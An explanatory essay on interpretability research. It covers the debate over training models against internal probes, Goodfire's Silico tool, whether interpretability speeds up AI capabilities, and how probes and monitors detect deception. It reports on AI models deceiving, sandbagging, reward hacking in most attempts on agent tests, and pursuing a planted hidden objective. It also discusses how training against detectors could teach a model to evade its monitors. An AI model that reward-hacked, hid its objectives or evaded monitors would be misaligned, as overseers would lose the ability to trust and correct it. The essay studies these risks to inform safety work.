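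The purpose of the training matters too. Nanda sees little danger in using internals to improve a model's coding style or adapt it to a user's culture. He expects more damage to auditing when developers use them to make a model safe. Preventing models from cheating on tasks fits both categories, and he thinks it might make deception in general harder to detect. The hallucination experiment looks fairly safe by his criteria, since the reward probes stayed fixed and Gemma could succeed by being accurate. Goodfire's November 2026 technique, which penalises a model when a probe for cheating fires, is closer to the case he warned about.

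Nanda also doubts that there is a reliable held-out check to protect. He knows of no lie detectors that he trusts, and he regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports as experimental, with no decisions depending on it. If he is right, critics are asking researchers to give up a promising training method to protect a check that doesn't work yet. But the check could still become reliable, and training practices adopted in the meantime might make that harder.

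Another defence of the general idea draws a comparison with the human brain. People feel pleased when they merely believe that a faraway friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the person's picture of the world, and human compassion doesn't usually fade with age. The researcher who made this comparison had no opinion on Goodfire, and thinks a good version for AI needs a theory nobody has developed yet.

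### What the critics answered

Several critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied to Nanda. One said Nanda had misdescribed the complaint. In this critic's view, people object to the prospect of Goodfire helping frontier developers train on internals for money, and few mind researchers studying the question. Nanda said he would be surprised if that were the company's main plan, partly because of conversations with its staff.

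Another critic rejected the charge that training on interpretability is held to a special standard. If a developer trains on behaviour, an auditor can still check the chain of thought, and if the developer trains on that as well, the auditor can check the activations, but there is nothing to check beyond those. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many methods, which won't necessarily fail together. More complex probes may still work when simple ones stop working, and a method that has failed for one concept may still work for another. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on the tools being independent of each other, which McGrath questions in a footnote.

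The same critic expects developers to get the burden of proof backwards. If a method seems to stop a model cheating and nobody has shown that it hides the cheating, they will probably use it, as some did when they trained on the chain of thought. Nanda thinks an independent researcher could easily test for hidden behaviour, even if a company selling the method never bothered. But he adds that finding it might not persuade anyone by itself. People gave up training on the chain of thought partly because it was clearly useful to read, and nobody has yet shown that reading a model's internals is useful for much beyond detecting misuse.

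A developer can train a model against a probe by calculating exactly how each activation should change to lower the probe's score, or by just rewarding responses that score well. Nanda finds rewards less worrying because they provide less precise information about how to evade the probe. A critic guessed that rewards are worse, because an exact calculation may defeat only that probe, while rewards may teach the model a general way of thinking without setting off probes. Goodfire used rewards, but the frozen copy removed any gain from such a habit, so its results can't settle the disagreement. Past reward models, which score responses for training, don't settle it either. They often consist of a simple classifier on a model's last layer, which makes them similar to probes. They have caused no obvious harm to interpretability, but few people have looked for it.

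### Could frontier developers easily adopt this?

Nanda takes some comfort from the practical difficulties. Frontier developers train their models with highly optimised software, and a mistake can be very expensive. He first called changing this software to use the models' internals a "massive pain". When someone asked why a developer couldn't run a probe in the last stages of training and add its score to the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be only fairly annoying. The developer would have to read the model's activations while it generates text, or run the finished text through a model again. He still expected developers to do this only for a large gain.

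Critics thought even this was exaggerated. One said the changes would take a few days at most, and that a probe uses so little memory and computing power that it is unlikely to disturb anything else. Another pointed out that developers already use many kinds of feedback in the last stages of training and never have enough.

The critics seem to be right about the simplest version. Goodfire's reward probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini to check the claims, and Anthropic already runs probes on its models in evaluations, so it has much of the software it would need. Choosing what a model learns from each gradient would be far harder, because it requires altering the central calculation of training. Technical difficulty may therefore delay McGrath's more ambitious plans, but it offers little protection against the method Goodfire has already published.

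### What Silico put on sale

Goodfire released its tool Silico on 30 April 2026, less than three months after McGrath's essay. According to MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, it lets engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training, with AI agents doing much of the complicated work. Goodfire had previously kept many of the techniques in-house. It first priced Silico case by case. Cognitive Revolution reports a later launch at $1,000 per user per month for businesses, about a hundredth of the cost of Goodfire's larger research contracts.

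In one demonstration, Goodfire researchers asked a model whether a company should disclose that its AI deceives people in 0.3% of cases, affecting 200 million users. The model answered no, because disclosure would hurt the business. When the researchers boosted neurons associated with transparency, it answered yes nine times out of ten. Eric Ho said that the model already had the necessary ethical reasoning, but that its assessment of commercial risk had outweighed it.

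After an engineer turns up a model's transparency neurons, the model may really be more open, or it may only have learned to give the approved answer to questions about disclosure. Finding out would require testing it in situations where it could conceal something itself. The change also makes auditing harder, because strong activation in those neurons might once have been a sign that the model was inclined to be open, but now may only reflect what the engineer did.

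Silico can also help with training data. Many models treat 9.11 as larger than 9.9, possibly because of neurons associated with Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, or with software versions. A developer can retrain the model to avoid using these neurons when it does maths. This use carries little risk because the correct answer is easy to check. Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told MIT Technology Review that Silico looks useful, but he objected to Ho's description of it as precision engineering and said Goodfire is "adding precision to the alchemy".

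Silico stays within the literal terms of McGrath's limit, which concerned frontier training runs. Customers need access to a model's parameters, so most of them can't use Silico on ChatGPT or Gemini, and Goodfire aims it at smaller companies that build their own models or adapt open-weight ones. Many customers train models of biology or materials, where hidden objectives hardly arise. But hidden behaviour can be a problem in any language model that a company trains against its own detectors.

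Goodfire's product falls short of the essay on this point. *Build AI models the way you write software*, the product page as of May 2026, offers customers health checks on a model's internals, help finding faults, and ways to change its behaviour. It doesn't mention keeping any of these tools out of training. Goodfire's *our series b* likewise lists both training methods and monitors for finished models as uses of intentional design, on one shared platform. A customer could train a chatbot to stop showing signs of dishonesty, check it with related tools and get a clean result, without knowing whether the chatbot had become more honest or the tools had only stopped detecting its dishonesty.

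Goodfire could address this by including a check that customers can't use for training, or by reporting how well its detectors work before and after training, as Prasad and colleagues did for hallucinations. The company also plans special prices and grants for safety research on Silico. With this support, outside researchers could plant a hidden objective in an open-weight model, train against signs of that objective, and publish which tools still find it.

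## Does interpretability speed up AI capabilities, and is that why it gets funded?

An engineer who finds out why a model treats 9.11 as larger than 9.9 has also found a way to improve the model's arithmetic. Some AI safety researchers worry about such improvements, though most people would welcome them. They fear that faster progress in "capabilities", meaning what AI models can do and how cheaply developers can build them, leaves less time to make powerful systems safe.

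Critics of interpretability say that it advances AI capabilities and that this explains why it attracts so much of the safety field's money and talent. Either claim could be true without the other. Interpretability might speed up AI even if its funders care only about safety, or companies might fund it hoping for better models and not get them.

### A space programme with military uses

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong in October 2024, claims that interpretability speeds up AI capabilities and that this is why it gets funded. It compares interpretability to the space race, which took 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. That figure surprised the writer until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city.

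The author suspects something similar explains why interpretability increasingly dominates alignment research. A developer who can see inside a model can notice where it works inefficiently and better judge whether a change has improved it. Researchers who think they are doing only safety work may therefore be building tools that AI companies will use to make better products and build dangerous systems sooner. The author advises them to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can think of a good use for it.

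Some readers questioned the history. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are of little use for delivering nuclear weapons. NASA also tended to adapt existing military rockets, so much of the technology passed from the military to NASA. Another reader thought Apollo's main purpose was to persuade neutral countries that America was winning the Cold War. That version of the analogy may suit interpretability better, since a company can fund safety research for its reputation even if the research doesn't improve its products.

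### Why people fund it and work on it

One commenter on the post said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. The commenter attributed the field's popularity to its well-defined projects and quick feedback, saying that most of the alignment research that might help with far more advanced AI offers neither and is miserable to work on. The commenter thought that too many researchers choose the easier problems, but saw no need for a commercial motive to explain it.

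Another commenter replied that the work of Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, has shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks. That probably improved many decisions about how to build them, much as a good algebra textbook helps researchers even if nobody can name a discovery it led to. The sceptical commenter answered that companies usually underinvest in such benefits because they are so widely spread and hard to trace. If so, Olah's influence is evidence that interpretability advances capabilities, but companies are less likely to be funding it for that reason. This argument isn't decisive, because some company leaders do invest in things that bring benefits only years later.

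Career prospects may matter more than products in drawing people to interpretability research. A young researcher who does an interpretability project learns skills that well-paid engineering jobs also require, and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind know how to judge that kind of work. One commenter was confident that this draws many people into the field. Another asked whether people who already like engineering instead choose interpretability because it is the branch of alignment that resembles it. Both explanations address why people become interpretability researchers, but they don't explain much about why anyone pays them.

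Another commenter was sympathetic to the view that commercial motives drive much of the safety work at AI companies, and that this work does almost nothing to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But they doubted that interpretability gets much more money because of its direct commercial value, and guessed that such value explains less than half of the funding for safety teams focused on takeover. Safety teams also bring good publicity, reassure employees who care about the risks, and may reduce the burden of regulation. The guess is based on personal experience, and there are no published accounts to check it against.

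Readers of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) argued about how freely Anthropic's interpretability team could choose its research. One guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company improve its models. Another expected it to have almost complete freedom. The first reader then described a subtler pressure, in which researchers want to impress colleagues who are most excited by work that improves capabilities. This could influence research without any instruction from managers, and it would be hard to detect from outside.

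The commenters wrote before most of the venture capital arrived, including Goodfire's $150 million round. Goodfire's investors expect interpretability to make money, so a commercial explanation fits the field's funding better now than it did then. But a product can be valuable without making AI more capable. For example, a bank might pay for a probe that blocks a model's false statements.

Commercial motives don't explain philanthropic funding well, since funders such as Schmidt Sciences want research on deception rather than better products. The value of interpretability also didn't seem obvious to everyone in AI. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. It reports that success stories were multiplying, but that researchers in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

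Interpretability could also take too much of the safety budget, even if it doesn't advance capabilities. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that overinvestment could leave AI systems less safe if it displaces behavioural safeguards or better safety training. They want investors to estimate how much safety the money would buy elsewhere before making large commitments, but venture capitalists have little reason to make that comparison.

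### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The usual example of interpretability advancing capabilities began with a discovery at Anthropic. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and her colleagues described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Mrs Dalloway once, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Olsson's team argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

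Transformers, the usual design for language models, do this with attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. When a text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. State space models avoid this growth by carrying a fixed-size memory through the text, but at the time they were clearly worse at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the induction task, a special symbol appears among random letters, and when it appears again at the end, the model must repeat the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs had trouble remembering particular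 tokens and comparing tokens across a text, so they built a new layer, H3, to do both.

H3 has a short memory of the last few tokens and a long memory that can hold a token for the rest of the text. When it reads the "2" in the example, the short memory shows that the previous token was "a", so H3 stores the "2" in the long memory. When "a" appears again, H3 releases the "2". It controls what to store and release by multiplying the contents of each memory by other signals from the text.

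The researchers then trained larger models, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text. The table gives each model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better).

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
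| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

Without attention, H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, which is good evidence that the tasks had identified a real weakness. But with two attention layers added (last column), Gated State Spaces also beat the transformer and came within 0.2 points of H3, despite having failed the induction task. Someone who had never heard of induction heads could therefore have got most of the hybrid's advantage by adding attention to an existing design.

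*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended H3 into a more general design. The team, which included several of H3's creators, described its test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by using larger vocabularies and much longer sequences, and used them to compare replacements for attention. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer while using 20% less computing power. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. The speed came from mathematics that required less computation, while the tasks helped the researchers see which of the more efficient designs could still do what attention does.

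The papers themselves document this chain of influence. Hobbhahn and Chan also report that two research teams, presumably those behind H3 and Hyena, confirmed that the work on induction heads had been a core motivation for their capabilities papers. It is much harder to show that H3 and Hyena depended on that work. Researchers had been testing neural networks on associative recall since at least 2014, and Fu and colleagues cite a separate source for that task. They also credit an earlier technique, linear attention, as an inspiration for the H3 layer, and they needed a new algorithm to make it run fast on real hardware. They mainly took a test of behaviour from interpretability, and anyone can run that test without looking inside a model.

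A paper that introduces a technique is also weak evidence that the technique will matter, as the sceptical commenter on the rocket post pointed out. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced attention in language models, but both had successors. In December 2023 Albert Gu and H3 co-creator Tri Dao published Mamba. Its basic block builds on H3, and they also tested it on an induction task. Companies such as AI21 and Nvidia have since combined Mamba layers with attention in their own models. Hyena's descendants are used to model DNA, whose sequences are extremely long, and form the basis of the genome models Evo and Evo 2. Interpretability researchers at Goodfire later studied the internals of Evo 2, whose design their field had helped to inspire.

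Interpretability therefore did contribute to capabilities here. The contribution looks modest, and similar designs might well have appeared without it.

### Gains since 2025

The clearest recent claims come from Goodfire, which expects intentional design to make learning more efficient in general. The training signal from its hallucination experiment takes little compute to produce and would be useful to anyone training a model for any purpose. But the experiment only made one fairly small model more reliable, which falls well short of advancing the frontier.

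Clear public examples from the frontier developers are harder to find. Amodei wrote of a commercial advantage that Anthropic hoped to gain, not one it already had. But the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none exist, because a company that had found a cheaper way to train its best model would have good reason to keep it secret. When the sceptical commenter said that interpretability had made no major difference, someone asked how anyone could be sure they would have heard if it had.

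Interpretability's limits are better evidence. Barez and colleagues sort the field's risks into four categories, and faster progress in capabilities isn't one of them. As interpretability researchers, they may be inclined to think well of the field, but they say plainly that its methods scale badly. Training one of the more detailed tools on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider the same work on frontier models intractable for now.

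Hobbhahn and Chan think an interpretability tool's value for capabilities probably grows with its value for alignment, so the lack of capability gains may only mean that the tools aren't yet good enough for either. One researcher they consulted thought that proper alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand roughly as good as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that could probably also build much better models than today's, since developers found current designs largely by trial and error.

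### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post because several people had worried that interpretability research could speed up capabilities. Publishing lets more people work on alignment, brings newcomers into the field and exposes mistakes. It can also help capabilities researchers by giving them ideas, as induction heads did, or tools that shorten their trial and error. An attempt to make a network easier to understand could in principle also directly make it more capable, but Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this. Publishing a deception detector also carries a risk, because developers could then train models against it.

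They recommend judging each finding separately. Researchers should first show a risky finding to a few trusted people, but can publish a harmless one widely. A discovery about how neural networks work in general is riskier than a new probe or the description of one more circuit. A good explanation of superposition, for example, might also show how to run transformers with a tenth of the computing power. Because a few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities, a researcher who has published five minor results without harm can't assume that a major one will be safe.

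*Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (NicholasKross, 2023) argues that research is dangerous when it gives a sharper picture of a model without any reliable way to change it, and less dangerous when it helps people steer the model. Hobbhahn and Chan, by contrast, would treat many detection methods as fairly safe, because these rarely suggest a better design. They judge a result by what a capabilities researcher could learn from it, whereas NicholasKross judges it by whether it gives people more control over AI. Steering does give people control, but a company can just as easily use that control to make its product more useful.

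One commenter argued that because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, publishing helps safety proportionally more than it helps capabilities. Another replied that it is "all one tech tree", because the knowledge needed to align a model is largely the same as the knowledge needed to build a stronger one. Quantum mechanics, similarly, doesn't divide into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. James Payor thought that each gain in understanding tends to help somebody build a larger and more complicated network, which researchers then have to work out from scratch.

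One commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who sees interpretability as a set of software tools that improve because thousands of people use and fix them, which secrecy would prevent. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models. That would mean progress about 10% faster, though nobody has measured the real effect. The trade looks better to someone who agrees with Amodei that nothing can stop AI progress but that people can still change the order in which they build things.

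Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wants more caution. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he praises the research but says there are reasons to keep some of it closed. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that, ideally, a large community would share its findings freely among its members but not with outsiders, and would promise not to use them to advance capabilities until people understand intelligence well enough to do so wisely. In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Neel Nanda opposed secrecy. He thought that what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it, and said he would be sad if making models better became the way to win status in the field.

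Publishing interpretability research can also enable misuse, because knowledge of a model's internals can help people remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Barez and colleagues want researchers to be careful about what they disclose, but don't think the risk justifies restricting the research itself, since outsiders need access to it to repeat experiments and find failures.

### What changes when the research is for sale

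If Goodfire finds a better way to train models, it can keep the method secret and still let customers use it through a product such as Silico. Secrecy may slow the method's spread to rival developers, which is an advantage for those worried about capabilities. But it keeps the method from academics and auditors, who are the most likely to find out whether it also hides bad behaviour.

This is almost the reverse of Soares's proposal, in which a community would share its findings with other safety researchers and refuse to use them to improve AI. A company has a commercial reason to withhold its findings from other researchers, and its customers are paying for better models. Goodfire has promised not to work on self-improving superintelligence, but that promise still allows it to sell most ordinary improvements.

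Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, argued that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish. He wanted people who do take on risky work to have given up any claim to the profits. Startups, by contrast, usually pay researchers partly in shares, which rise in value if a method turns out to be powerful.

Commercial secrecy also makes a company's caution hard to interpret. Tom McGrath, for example, gives both commercial and safety reasons for not publishing more about intentional design. Goodfire could show that safety matters by letting independent safety researchers who don't compete with it examine the method in confidence, while leaving them free to report any danger they find. That would protect the trade secret almost as well as complete silence, so a refusal would suggest that the company was mainly protecting its profits or reputation.

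## Do paying customers need what detecting deception needs?

Goodfire's customers have a lot of influence over which methods it develops, whether or not it publishes them. If a customer's problem is similar enough to deception, the sale also pays for work that could help catch a deceptive model. Otherwise, an interpretability company could grow for years while learning little about deception, the danger that first justified the field.

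The table compares seven problems that interpretability companies and safety researchers work on.

| Problem | Labelled examples | Could the model work against detection? | How common | Cost of a miss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data leaks | Yes, and easy to invent | No | Common | Privacy breach, perhaps a fine | Businesses with customer data |
| Hallucination | Yes, if someone can look up the facts | Not normally, unless training rewards it | Common | From annoyance to a wrong medical decision | Businesses that sell answers |
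| Misuse by users | Yes, from past attacks and staged ones | Not normally, but the user can | Rare | Theft, sabotage or worse | Developers, hosts and large businesses |
| Rogue agent actions | Some, from tests and incidents | Sometimes | Common in some tests, less clear in ordinary use | Break-ins, including at other companies | Developers and businesses that run agents |
| Scientific discovery | For outcomes such as a diagnosis, but not for the unknown pattern | No | Unknown | A finding nobody makes | Drug and diagnostics companies |
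| Strategic deception | Mostly staged | Yes | Unknown | Possibly catastrophic | Developers, philanthropies, governments |
| Hidden objectives | Only planted ones | Yes | Unknown, perhaps absent | Possibly catastrophic | Developers, philanthropies, governments |

Most paying customers are in the upper rows, where someone can collect examples, train a detector and count its mistakes. Users who misuse a model try to avoid detection, but they can only change what they write. A model with a hidden objective might also change how it represents what it is doing, especially if training penalises it for setting off the detector.

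Scientific discovery, though it looks the least like a safety problem, resembles the search for hidden objectives in that nobody knows in advance what to look for. A company that studies a biology model therefore needs methods that find unexpected patterns, and those methods may also help an auditor. But Goodfire could use ordinary statistics to test its Alzheimer's finding on a group of patients, while an auditor who finds a suspicious pattern in a language model has no equivalent group to test it on.

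### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten's customers sometimes type names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses into messages to its AI agents. The company wanted to filter these out before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that had to be cheap enough to run on every message and had to miss very little personal information. Goodfire had to train the filter on invented messages to keep real users' data out of training, and couldn't see Rakuten's real messages to learn how the two differed.

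The filter passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one that replies to the customer. A probe reads the small model's activations at each token and classifies the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The researchers tried ordinary probes and probes that use autoencoder features.

The autoencoder probes found more of the personal data in real messages than the ordinary probes did. This surprised the researchers, because ordinary probes had mostly done better in tests by Google DeepMind and the MIT group. They suggest several reasons, including an unusually large gap between the invented and the real messages, a smaller autoencoder dictionary than in earlier studies, and the large amount of Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. In a separate test on English alone, the autoencoder probes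 had no advantage. One success under these conditions doesn't overturn the earlier results, but it shows that testing on a customer's messy data can reveal something that tidy academic datasets miss.

Goodfire reports that its probe achieved an F1 score of 96%, a measure that combines the share of personal data a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When the researchers asked the same Llama model to find the personal data, it scored 51%. Larger models did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. On a separate page for prospective customers, Goodfire says the probe is 15 to 500 times cheaper.

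The comparison with Llama favors the probe, because the probe had been trained for the task and Llama had only been given a prompt. DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same task, is a fairer comparison. It matched the autoencoder probe at finding items exactly and beat it at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire acknowledges this and says customers should just use fine-tuning in some settings. It argues that a company already running the small model can add more probes at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the existing ones.

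Rakuten deployed the autoencoder probes, which Goodfire calls the first known case of a business using autoencoders this way. But the probes don't examine the activations of the model that talks to Rakuten's customers. They use Llama to read text, which works because the personal data is in the text. If the main model were planning to deceive someone, the evidence might exist only in that model's activations, where the probes on Llama could not detect it.

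### Why most alarms can be false

In October 2026 Goodfire released monitors for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newer open-weight model, on Baseten, a platform where businesses run AI models. Press reports say the monitors caught either 93% of malicious sessions with 5.5% false alarms or 94% with 8.7%. These figures may describe different settings of the monitors.

With either pair, most alarms are false if malicious sessions are rare. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious. With the first pair, the monitors catch 93 of them but also flag 5.5% of the other 999,900 sessions, or about 55,000, so only about one alarm in 590 is real. The second pair produces about 87,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 930 is real.

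If half of the million sessions were malicious and the monitor's accuracy stayed the same, the first pair would give 465,000 true alarms and 27,500 false ones, so 94% of the alarms would be right. A test set with as many bad sessions as good ones therefore makes a monitor look far more useful than it will be in use.

A second check can make monitoring manageable when malicious sessions are rare. If a large model read every flagged session, confirmed 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, people would have to review about 84 malicious sessions and 550 harmless ones, so about one in eight would be malicious. A probe that takes little compute is useful here even though nearly all its alarms are false, because the large model then has to read about 55,000 sessions instead of a million.

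Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports figures from a similar problem. Snowflake, a cloud data company, built a detector for dangerous activity by AI agents and had reviewers examine 610 sessions it had flagged among the company's own staff and systems. They confirmed 21 as dangerous, labelled 2 more as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561 were legitimate work, such as security reviews and permission checks, that looked like an attack. The detector reads the record of what an agent did and doesn't use activations, so false alarms aren't unique to interpretability. Because the reviewers started from flagged sessions, the figures don't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

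Snowflake's reviewers could settle most cases because they had the original request, the agent's actions and evidence of who had authorised those actions. A reviewer who receives an alarm for strategic deception may have much less evidence. A skilfully deceptive reply will look honest, so rereading it won't help. The reviewer needs another way to establish what the model believed or wanted, and if a reliable one existed, people might not need the probe.

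### Training a probe to recognise deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research made one of the best-known attempts to detect deception. The researchers needed labelled examples, so they told Llama 3.3 70B to be honest or dishonest and collected its activations as it processed the same statements under both instructions. They made a second training set from short role-playing scenes in which the model answered honestly or deceptively.

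The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic situations. In one, the model acts as a trader who has used an illegal tip and has to explain the trade to a manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The probes ranked a deceptive response above an honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the situation. When the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses caused a false alarm, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

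These are very good results for a probe trained on simple instructions to lie. But if 100 responses in a million were deceptive, the same threshold would give nearly 10,000 false alarms and catch at most 99 of the deceptive responses. The researchers considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence. Their prompts also led to some of the deceptive behaviour they tested. A model that deceives because it was told to, or to fit a story, may represent what it is doing differently from a model that deceives for its own ends.

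Liars' Bench, a larger collection published later in 2025, tests detectors on different kinds of lie. It contains more than 70,000 honest and dishonest answers from four open-weight models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone, where looking inside a model ought to add the most. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that attempts to detect lies with autoencoders, which map a model's features, have generally failed to beat simpler methods.

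Some related behaviours supply better examples because models do them without being asked. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, collected natural and prompted misbehaviour by AI agents to test how well monitors can spot it. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score, had already appeared in real models. For sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and sabotage, METR could point only to hypotheses and to models that researchers had built to show the behaviour.

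In September 2026 Goodfire's researchers looked for a signal of reward hacking in three strong open models. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how they found a direction by taking a difference of means on simple invented pieces of code. They checked what the direction meant by finding internet texts that activated it strongly, including one about manufacturers who build computers to be fast only during the speed test. Their probes caught cases that another model missed when reading the chain of thought. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, also used simple classifiers on autoencoder features to detect reward hacking while fine-tuned models were still writing.

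Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of its models' attempts at three common tests for agents. This included recognising a test, reasoning about hidden checks and copying a solution from memory when the instructions required working it out. A model that copies a remembered answer has disobeyed its instructions but hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Reward hacking is also common enough that researchers can collect plenty of examples and quickly check whether a probe is right, while researchers studying hidden objectives can do neither.

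Real incidents will gradually provide more examples of deception, but the examples will be biased because undetected deception never enters the training data. A probe trained on known cases could become very good at finding the kinds of deception people can already find.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic's auditing game, which Amodei mentioned, also dates from 2025 but tested a different skill. Several blue teams had to work out for themselves what flaw had been planted in a model.

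The flaw was an objective that Anthropic trained the model to pursue but not admit to. The model aimed for high scores from its reward models, even when it could predict that users wouldn't want the result. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases in these reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones that the researchers described only during testing. It had apparently learned a general objective, not just how to exploit particular biases.

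Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three identified the objective within three days. They searched the data, tried to provoke behavior that would reveal the objective, and examined the model's internals with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and failed.

This is encouraging evidence that people can discover a hidden objective when they have enough access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, since the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases. A real hidden objective might arise by accident from millions of rewards, without any document that mentions it. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find. Auditors of a normal model might find nothing, and they would then have to decide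 whether to trust that result.

Four teams and one planted objective also can't show how often such an audit works. To measure that, researchers would need many models with different flaws, and some with none, to see how often auditors report a flaw that isn't there. Schmidt Sciences' planned blinded contest would help. Few of Goodfire's customers have a reason to pay for such a contest, since they want to know about the model they have.

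### What frontier developers rely on

Of all customers, frontier developers have the strongest interest in both kinds of problem. Their system cards give some idea of how much they trust interpretability.

Anthropic uses interpretability the most openly. In its 2026 system cards, it mainly uses model internals to question the results of behavioural tests, for instance by measuring how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test or by steering Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress such recognition. These experiments are valuable because they can lower confidence in a good result. But nobody has shown that they could replace the behavioural tests, and in February 2026 Neel Nanda still regarded them as experimental. Goodfire cites the results on chain-of-thought monitoring in GPT-6 Astra's system card, but these are more a reason to want interpretability than evidence that OpenAI relied on it before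 release.

Developers seem more willing to rely on interpretability for everyday monitoring. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. The base-rate example requires this same arrangement, in which a detector that uses few resources is backed by checks that use progressively more.

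OpenAI evaluates the system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it. These methods are all useful, but recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed, and simulated attacks are limited to what their designers thought of. The company also considers it a separate problem to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide, so it evidently takes seriously the danger that training can teach a model to avoid its monitors.

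### Would a better model do just as well?

A developer can also raise a safety score without doing any safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues proposed a way to detect this. They collected many language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and calculated one capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of tests that accounts for most of the differences between models. Then they measured how closely each safety test's results correlated with that score.

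If the correlation is close to 1, the safety test ranks models in much the same order as a general ability test would. Developers could then raise the safety score just by building a more capable model, and call it progress in safety. Several popular safety tests have this problem, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with misconceptions. The researchers recommend that safety work concentrate on problems that don't go away as models get more capable.

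A model that knows more facts will usually hallucinate less, so a customer who can wait a few months for a better model may not need interpretability. Goodfire used training and monitoring to cut Gemma's false claims while its scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, which suggests that the reduction did not come from a general improvement in the model. But customers have no reason to care whether an improvement came from interpretability or from a bigger model, so the market for interpretability work on hallucination could disappear before researchers fully understand the problem.

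By at least one measure, however, safety researchers can't leave deception to general progress. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues published MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. This separates honesty from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

Deception raises a further problem that facts don't, because a more capable model may be better at hiding what it does. Testers could then see less deception even as the model deceives more, and a detector would still have to find it. Thomas Fel, a researcher at Goodfire, told Booth that the company is betting on a "cleaner" representation of concepts in larger models, which could help the detector. This is unproven, since Goodfire had tested its November training technique only on models about a three-hundredth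 of the size of frontier systems. If Goodfire is right, a probe might score higher on a new model because the model is more capable, rather than because the method is better.

### What carries over from customers' work

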